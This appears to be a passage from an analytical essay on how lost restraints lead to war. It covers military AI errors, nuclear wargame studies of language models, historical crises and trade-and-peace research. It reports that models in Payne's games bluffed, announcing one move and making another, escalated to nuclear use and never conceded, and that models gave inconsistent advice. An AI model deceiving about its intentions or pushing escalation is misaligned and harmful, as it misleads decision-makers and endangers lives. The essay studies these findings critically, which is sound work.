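In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo that promises to put AI models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel." Hegseth also promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers."

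The Pentagon still has principles that require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable and its personnel to use appropriate judgement. But Schuler, citing CNN, describes different parts of the military using different systems under different safety procedures. Officials justify the speed by saying that the United States must not fall behind China. The same kind of pressure led Uber's engineers to switch off an emergency brake. Nobody has shown that the January strategy caused the analyst's error, but an analyst has less reason to add a check when superiors call checks "barriers".

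Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. In a letter described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote that no intelligence report should contain AI-generated errors, especially one that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed country. They also criticised the administration for revoking the national security memorandum NSM-25 and for treating oversight as an obstacle. The letter relied on press reports, so it does not confirm CNN's account.

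The senators also cited a missile strike in late February that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. An AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated geographical data for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and its computer systems did not share information.

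In the Minab case, someone had written down the right information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Better software might have found the note. But AI can also suggest targets much faster than people can check them. Checking a thousand targets for just ten minutes each takes more than 160 hours, so a military that uses AI to find targets needs either to add many reviewers or to strike fewer targets.

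### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied what happens when a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, goes beyond supplying information and recommends or chooses military action. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

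The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose what it actually did, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation but showed the models only the descriptions.

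The game also had an accident rule, under which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The opposing model had no information to distinguish the accident from an intended attack.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation. The counts in brackets are Payne's percentages applied to each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

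| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% (12) | 64% (9) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% (11) | 29% (4) | 7% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% (9) | 36% (5) | 14% (2) |

Tactical weapons are nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield, while strategic strikes would hit the enemy's homeland. The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes games in which a model reached any higher level, and one of those levels is a threat.

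Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule caused two all-out wars in its games, once after it had chosen a large nuclear campaign and once after it had chosen only a final warning. In some footnotes, Payne describes these wars as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main account makes clear that they were not.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A settlement within the bargaining range often requires one side to give something up, so a leader who relied on such a model for options might never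 see one that would end the crisis.

Opponents also could not rely on the models' announcements. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time in low-stakes turns, but after the crisis had escalated, it usually went further than it had said it would. Threats led opponents to escalate in response more often than to comply.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 escalated more often and won more matches when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of its matches. Deadlines also weakened restraint among human leaders, most clearly in Japan in the autumn of 1941.

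The 17% is one game out of six, and "every time" is eight out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would come up by chance about three times in a thousand. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the deadlines may not explain it either. Payne built them into particular scenarios and acknowledges that a scenario, such as one about a collapsing regime, may encourage escalation by itself. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

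The rules may have mattered too, since every game ended with a winner and a loser. If losing after a nuclear strike counts no worse than losing without one, a player about to lose has reason to strike whenever that offers any chance of winning. Real leaders, unlike the players, live in the country that would be hit in return.

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but did not have people play the same game, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. The three companies have since released newer models. The experiment is good evidence that capable models can escalate sharply when circumstances change, but it does not show how often they would do so in a real crisis.

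### Asking once, and asking again

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for one recommendation at a time rather than running whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on nuclear escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to some scenarios. They gave each model every prompt five times.

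In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, conventional or nuclear threats, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

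These figures look much lower than Payne's partly because Payne's are per game, and each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of games. The chance would have to be between about 6% and 12% per turn to reach Payne's range of 64% to 86%. The remaining difference could come from the rivalry in Payne's games, the way Payne counted nuclear use, or the models, since only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies.

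The most useful finding of Jensen and colleagues may be how often the models' answers were inconsistent. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer all five times. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time on a particular question, an official who asks it five times has about a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Officials who already favour a threat could keep asking until they got that recommendation, then report it as the AI's advice.

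The models' answers also depended on details that may not justify different answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically sensible, and that they cannot tell from their test. But an analyst who used one of these models to predict North Korea's behaviour could easily mistake a stereotype for evidence. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

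A model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Two allies working in different languages could therefore give the same model the same facts and get different advice.

Earlier experiments had found some of this. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran war games among invented countries and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern. In rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues are more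 cautious, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed with the scenario.

Of these four studies, only Lamparth's compared models with people in the same crisis, so it is the most relevant to whether AI advice would be worse than human advice. But its models are now more than two years old. Together, the experiments are better evidence that models are inconsistent than that they are warlike. It is harder for an official to allow for an adviser whose answer depends on the wording of the question than for one who is always too aggressive.

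### AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. These promises rule out letting a computer launch missiles by itself, but they do not cover the information people receive before they decide. In the Chinese ship case, people made every decision, including the decision to send up the aircraft.

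James Johnson, the political scientist who wrote about disinformation in South Asia, applies Posen's account of inadvertent escalation to AI in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2022). He asks how AI could affect each of Posen's three sources of danger, including the fog of war. According to Payne, Johnson later argued that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make the reasoning behind them harder to follow, making it harder for each side to send and read signals.

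The ship incident supports the part of this argument about the fog of war, but not the idea that AI forced anyone to hurry. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so the officials had time to check, and they did. Johnson's concern about time applies much better to missiles, where a government might have only minutes.

A government might see an advantage in giving up some human control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable, because a leader cannot back down at the last moment. Fearon's model explains the attraction, since a state that binds itself in advance does not need its rival to trust its word. But the system would also carry out the threat after a false alarm.

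### Could AI make warning safer?

There is a good case that AI could help prevent a mistaken launch. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a huge Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers contacted the stations that ran the warning satellites and radars, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and concluded that the alarm was false. AI could compare readings from many more sensors than a few officers can by telephone, and do it faster.

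Using AI to check sensors could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose they have eight minutes, as Soviet planners feared in 1983, and checking the sensors by hand takes five. They would have three minutes left to decide. If AI did the checking in one minute, they would have seven. AI could also give analysts a tool that Operation RYAN lacked, by tracing reports to their origins and showing when ten alarming messages came from a single source.

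It is less certain that leaders would use the extra minutes to think. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that leaders who expect a rival to move faster may feel they have to do the same. If both governments used the time AI saved to act sooner, neither would be safer. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate has much less reason to rush, so secure submarines may do more than better software to slow decisions down.

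A second AI system can check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% will get past both. If they share the same training data and tend to fail on the same cases, close to 10% could get past both. In the ship case, the analyst used AI the second time only to format the answer, so that step did not check it.

Nuclear warning is also especially hard for a system that learns from examples, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack and developers would have to rely on simulations. The models in Payne's games often predicted their opponents well when there was no deadline, but they could miss a change in behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly acted with more restraint than it announced, and Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.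 In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike but still predicted only a threat.

For now, AI seems more useful for finding reasons to doubt an alarm than for confirming one. Officers lose some time checking an unfounded doubt, which could be serious during a real attack, but they could lose their last chance to stop a mistaken retaliation if AI wrongly confirms an attack.

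Officials stopped the boarding by going back to the intelligence behind the report. The Pentagon could have that check done earlier by requiring analysts to attach the original material and mark which conclusions came from a model. A second analyst could also read the material before seeing the model's answer. This might take a few hours for a suspicious cargo, but for a missile warning, the people who run the sensors would have to be ready to answer within a minute or two, as they were in 1979.

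## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Chinese ship is the last of the eight cases. The table puts the same four questions to all of them.

| Case | Restraint lost, and why | How this raised the risk | What leaders intended | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, 1914 | Germany stopped holding Austria-Hungary back, for fear of losing its ally | War plans left little time to negotiate, and Germany expected to grow weaker | A local war, at the risk of a general one | Germany wanted a continental war |
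| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Oil sales, which Washington stopped to put pressure on Japan | Each month of waiting used up fuel | Washington wanted to gain time; Tokyo chose war | Japan was already set on conquest |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | UN peacekeepers, whom Egypt sent away during a show of force | The armies faced each other and Israel could not stay mobilised | Egypt closed the strait and Israel attacked, both deliberately | Long hostility, or an Israeli war of choice |
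| NATO and the Soviet Union, 1983 | High-level contact and warning time, lost through pressure and new missiles | An exercise could look like an attack | Neither side wanted war | The danger was small |
| Nuclear arms control, 2002 to 2026 | Limits and inspections, which both governments found inconvenient | Each side may arm against the worst case | More freedom to arm, not war | Ukraine and China's build-up would have ended the limits anyway |
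| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Trade, diplomats and a water treaty, cut as punishment | Few penalties remained short of force | Limited, deliberate strikes | India's policy of retaliation |
| United States and China | Some trade and chip sales, cut to protect industry and technology | Less to lose over Taiwan, and fear of an AI lead | Apparently no preparation for war | The Taiwan dispute is much older |
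| The Chinese ship, 2026 | Reliable intelligence, lost through a chatbot's error | A false report nearly led to an armed boarding | To stop weapons parts | An ordinary wartime intelligence mistake |

Three of these cases became full-scale wars, and India and Pakistan fought for four days. The other four have not led to fighting between the rivals.

### Patterns in the eight cases

Countries usually lost several restraints at once. The departure of the UN force in 1967 alone removed a buffer, a source of warning and Nasser's excuse for leaving the Strait of Tiran open. But the number of restraints lost did not reliably predict what happened next. Germany and Russia were still trading heavily when they went to war, while India and Pakistan had cut nearly all their ties but stopped fighting after four days.

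Deadlines fit the outcomes better. In 1914, 1941 and 1967, one side thought that waiting would greatly reduce its chance of winning. Nobody faced such a deadline in the other five cases. If deadlines had nothing to do with war, the three cases with deadlines would be the same as the three full-scale wars only one time in 56. However, those wars are also the only cases in which at least one side lacked nuclear weapons, and that match is just as unlikely to occur by chance. Eight cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

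Leaders also helped create the deadlines. Japan was losing its oil gradually, for example, but its military chiefs responded by demanding a decision by mid-October.

False beliefs played a part in several cases, and accurate corrections were often available. Egypt ignored the correction it received in 1967, but Stanislav Petrov and the officials who stopped the boarding caught errors they had nothing to gain from. Better information about American strength would probably not have stopped Japan's leaders, who already doubted that they could win.

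In all four cases that led to fighting, governments ordered the first attacks, though not always the governments that had removed the restraint. Japan attacked after the United States cut off the oil, and Israel attacked after Egypt dismissed the peacekeepers.

### What a list of wars cannot show

Anyone who studies only wars can find a lost restraint before most of them, even if losing restraints does not make war more likely. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 pairs of rivals lose a restraint, and 8 of those 800 go to war. Of the 200 pairs that lose none, 2 go to war. A historian who looks only at the 10 wars will find a lost restraint before 8 of them, but the rate of war is 1% in both groups.

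Including cases without a war reduces this bias but does not remove it. All eight cases involve a restraint that weakened or failed, so they are weak evidence of how often rivals fight when their restraints hold. The closest comparisons are earlier episodes in which the restraints lost later were still in place: the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, Egypt's move into Sinai in 1960 and India's strike across the Line of Control in 2016. The first two ended without a war between the main rivals, but India attacked despite the restraints. These comparisons are not a random sample either, because people remember them for their resemblance to better-known crises.

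Political scientists and economists try to avoid this problem by studying thousands of pairs of countries year by year, including the many that never fight.

### Trade, democracy and shared organisations

Much of this work tests Immanuel Kant's 1795 proposal that representative government, trade and international law could together keep the peace. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) use records of nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 to study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end far short of war.

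Their earlier estimates compare a typical pair of states with pairs that have more of each Kantian influence. A dispute is 33% less likely in a given year if the less democratic state is more democratic by one standard deviation, a fairly large difference. It is 43% less likely if both states depend economically on their trade with each other, and 24% less likely if they share many international organisations. With all three, the reduction is 71%. This figure comes from multiplying the separate effects together (0.67 × 0.57 × 0.76 = 0.29), so it does not show that they reinforce one another.

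Peace may also cause trade, a problem known as reverse causation. Companies avoid places where a war might destroy their goods, and governments restrict sales to likely enemies. Pairs of countries at peace would then trade more even if trade did nothing to prevent war.

Oneal and Russett test whether past trade between two countries helps predict disputes between them, after accounting for the countries' past disputes. They conclude that it does, especially for disputes in which soldiers die, and that disputes also reduce trade. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but trade can change before a dispute without causing it. If traders see a conflict coming and pull out, the fall in trade will come first and look like the cause. If buyers instead rush to stock up before an expected embargo, as Japan did in 1940, the rise in trade would hide a real effect of trade on disputes.

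Researchers also disagree about how to account for a pair of countries' history of disputes. One group found that the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant once it controlled for the years since the last dispute. Oneal and Russett reply that trade grows as peace lasts, so this control can absorb some of trade's effect. Their objection is reasonable, but it means that the estimated size of the effect depends on how researchers account for that history, and the data cannot show which method is right.

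Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, found that democracies and countries that depend on each other's trade are more likely to join the same organisations, so shared membership may also be partly a sign of good relations.

A more basic criticism is that pairs of countries are not independent. A data set could record Germany's wars with Russia, France and Belgium in 1914 as three conflicts, although they all followed from one war plan. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* re-examined the Kantian findings with a method that accounts for such links and for geography. The variables for trade, democracy and organisations lost most of their statistical power, though more democratic pairs still had fewer disputes.

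The evidence that democracies rarely fight each other is the hardest to explain away. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculates that an unknown cause of both democracy and peace would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to account for the whole pattern.

Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open capital markets and similar national interests explain the peace that others credit to democracy. Open markets could restrain governments because investors withdraw their money when war threatens, as French lenders did from Berlin in 1911. The supplement to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tested financial openness and dependence on trade as alternative explanations in different periods. Only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough to be a possible explanation, and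 only with Gartzke's own measure of democracy. Markets are therefore unlikely to explain away the democratic peace, but they may still discourage war.

None of this helps much with the eight cases, because none was a conflict between two secure democracies. India and Pakistan come closest, since both hold elections, but Pakistan's army chief had a large say in whether to fight.

### When trade with others weakens the tie

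Trade with one country can make it easier to fight another. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) uses a bargaining model like Fearon's, in which trade between two rivals makes them more willing to compromise. But trade with the rest of the world gives each of them other suppliers and customers, so losing trade with the rival does less harm.

They tested this on military disputes from 1950 to 2000, leaving out those that involved only threats. The table shows their estimates for the year 2000 for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and what the estimates would have been if trade had returned to its 1970 level.

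| Level of trade | Yearly chance of a military dispute |
| --- | --- |
| As it was in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries back to 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else back to 1970 | 3.41% |
| Both back to 1970 | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade made a dispute between close neighbours about a fifth more likely. The effect was much smaller for countries further apart and almost zero beyond 2,000 kilometres.

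To deal with reverse causation, Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years earlier and looked for changes in trade that had nothing to do with a quarrel between the two countries. One source was Europe's tariff reductions for poorer countries, which were likely to increase a country's total trade regardless of its relations with its neighbour. Both effects remained, although only the harmful effect of trade with other countries was consistent across their tests. The benefit of trade between the two countries was less consistent, perhaps because trade figures are unreliable for countries in conflict.

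In this model, the United States and China weaken the restraint between them by trying to find other suppliers. The estimates would predict hardly any effect for two countries so far apart, but that distance may be misleading, because a war between them would probably be over Taiwan, which is next to China.

### Alliances that last

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) models alliances as well as trade. Countries can attack together with their allies, and a country under attack can call on its allies for help. Alliances take resources to maintain, so governments drop any they do not need for defence. A network is stable only if no attack can succeed, no new alliance would allow one to succeed, and every existing alliance is necessary.

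Without trade, no network meets all three conditions. Countries that keep few alliances have few defenders, so some new coalition can defeat one of them. Trade gives countries a reason to keep partners they do not need militarily. It also makes those partners less willing to join an attack on each other, because they would lose a customer.

The historical record broadly fits. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70% to 95%. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than nine-tenths after 1960, partly because many new states were too far apart to fight each other. Wars per country, a fairer measure, fell by about two-thirds.

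The direct test is less convincing. For countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other, Jackson and Nei estimate that an increase in trade of one standard deviation reduces the odds of war by a factor of nearly 30 million, an implausibly large effect that probably reflects how few wars such countries fought. When they looked only at the start of new wars and accounted for the same pairs of countries appearing in the data year after year, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons, growing wealth and the spread of democracy could also help explain the peace.

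Their model also assumes that everyone knows who would win, so it cannot cover the misjudgements that mattered in several of the cases, or the way a weaker ally can draw a stronger one into war. After accounting for trade and the other influences, Oneal and Russett found that allies were no less likely than other pairs of countries to have disputes with each other.

Together, the studies provide some evidence that trade between two neighbours makes fighting less likely. They do not establish how much less likely, and most of them measure disputes that never came near war.

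### Leaders who hold back

Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Few wars have begun without political leaders' approval, and leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States did not retaliate. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran attacked Israel with many drones and missiles. Neither event led immediately to full-scale war.

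The United States and Iran were at war two years later. This does not refute Lin-Greenberg, because a government can hold back in one crisis and choose to fight in another. His account also fits the eight cases. Every attack had official approval, and in 2025 India and Pakistan both did far less than they could have.

But showing that leaders approved a war does not explain why they thought it worthwhile. In the model that Martin and colleagues use, every leader is rational and nobody fires by accident, yet changes in trade still alter how often bargaining ends in war. A trade minister may find new suppliers with no thought of war, and years later a different minister may refuse a concession because the country no longer needs its rival's goods. The second minister knowingly risked war, but nobody planned the change that made the risk seem acceptable.

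This reply could be made about almost any war, since some change in incentives nearly always comes first. It is convincing only with evidence that the people who chose war were thinking about the change. There is such evidence for German fears of Russia's growth before 1914, Japan's oil shortage in 1941 and Israel's military forecasts in 1967, but much less for India in 2025.

### From smaller wars to a great-power war

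The war of 1914 began as a conflict between a great power and a small neighbour. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues published a model of how smaller wars, including civil wars, could still draw in great powers. It multiplies four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often this leads to dangerous escalation, and how often efforts to defuse it fail. They call the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but because it includes the rate of smaller wars, it is easier to read as the expected number of great-power wars a year.

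They give no numerical estimates. The numbers below are invented to show how the factors work together.

| | Without AI | AI adds pressure | AI adds pressure but helps to end crises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New smaller wars a year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Great powers join on opposite sides | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Dangerous escalation follows | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Efforts to defuse it fail | 10% | 15% | 5% |
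| Expected great-power wars a year | 0.0050 | 0.0126 | 0.0042 |

In the second column, three modest changes multiply the risk by about two and a half. The last factor contributes most, because a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% raises the failure rate by half, from 10% to 15%. In the third column, AI makes crises more common but easier to end, and the risk is slightly lower than at the start. Whether AI makes this kind of war more likely could therefore depend mainly on how it affects communication and checking during a crisis.

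Kempkey and colleagues expect the pressure to grow. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to support a side in someone else's war, and a drone that misidentifies its target could hit a great power's forces. They also think fabricated material could make crisis talks harder, though they accept that better warning and communication tools might offset or reverse this. They are more confident that the risk will rise than that the increase will be large.

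The Cold War is the main evidence against the view that proxy wars lead to direct war between their backers. It included dozens of proxy wars, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, but no direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the superpowers were managing a high risk, citing 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. Those alarms show that officers had a lot to check, but they don't show that proxy wars had brought the superpowers close to fighting.

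The Cold War record makes a very high risk per conflict unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller risk that would add up to an alarming one over several decades. If there were forty such wars and each had a 2% chance of leading to a superpower war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been about 45%. At 7% each, it would have been only about 5%.

The model also multiplies its factors as if each could change without affecting the others. Kempkey and colleagues note that proxies can limit escalation because they let a great power pursue its aims without openly fighting. Russia relied partly on proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous after it invaded openly in 2022. If deeper but deniable involvement makes escalation less likely, raising the second factor should lower the third, and simply multiplying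 them will exaggerate the danger.

### Rebuilding restraints

Rivals can sometimes restore a restraint without settling their quarrel. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often followed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required crews to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and not aim guns or missile launchers in mock attacks. Naval officers also met every year to go over complaints.

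The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other did. In a 1985 study, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged it a success in reducing serious incidents. Reverse causation is possible here too, because the superpowers signed the agreement while their relations were improving. But it stayed in force after détente collapsed, which suggests that it did more than reflect a friendly period. It could not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to make them leave waters the Soviet Union claimed.

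Such arrangements are less useful if governments suspend them to show displeasure. China cancelled maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only after the two countries' presidents met in November 2023, so they were suspended while relations were bad and the risk of a collision mattered most.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Governments could agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces and how to signal what they are doing. Each side could check much of this by watching, as at sea, without seeing the other's software.

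Autonomous systems would make some of the old rules harder to apply. A naval officer who comes too close can apologise by radio, but a drone may have no crew and no operator in contact with it. The other side would have to decide whether it was malfunctioning or following orders, and a government that had ordered the approach could blame the software. Regular meetings might help, because an excuse becomes less believable each time a government uses it. The 1972 agreement also dealt mostly with ships that flew their countries' flags. Rules for autonomous systems will do little if governments deny that the drones are theirs, as Pakistan did in May 2025.
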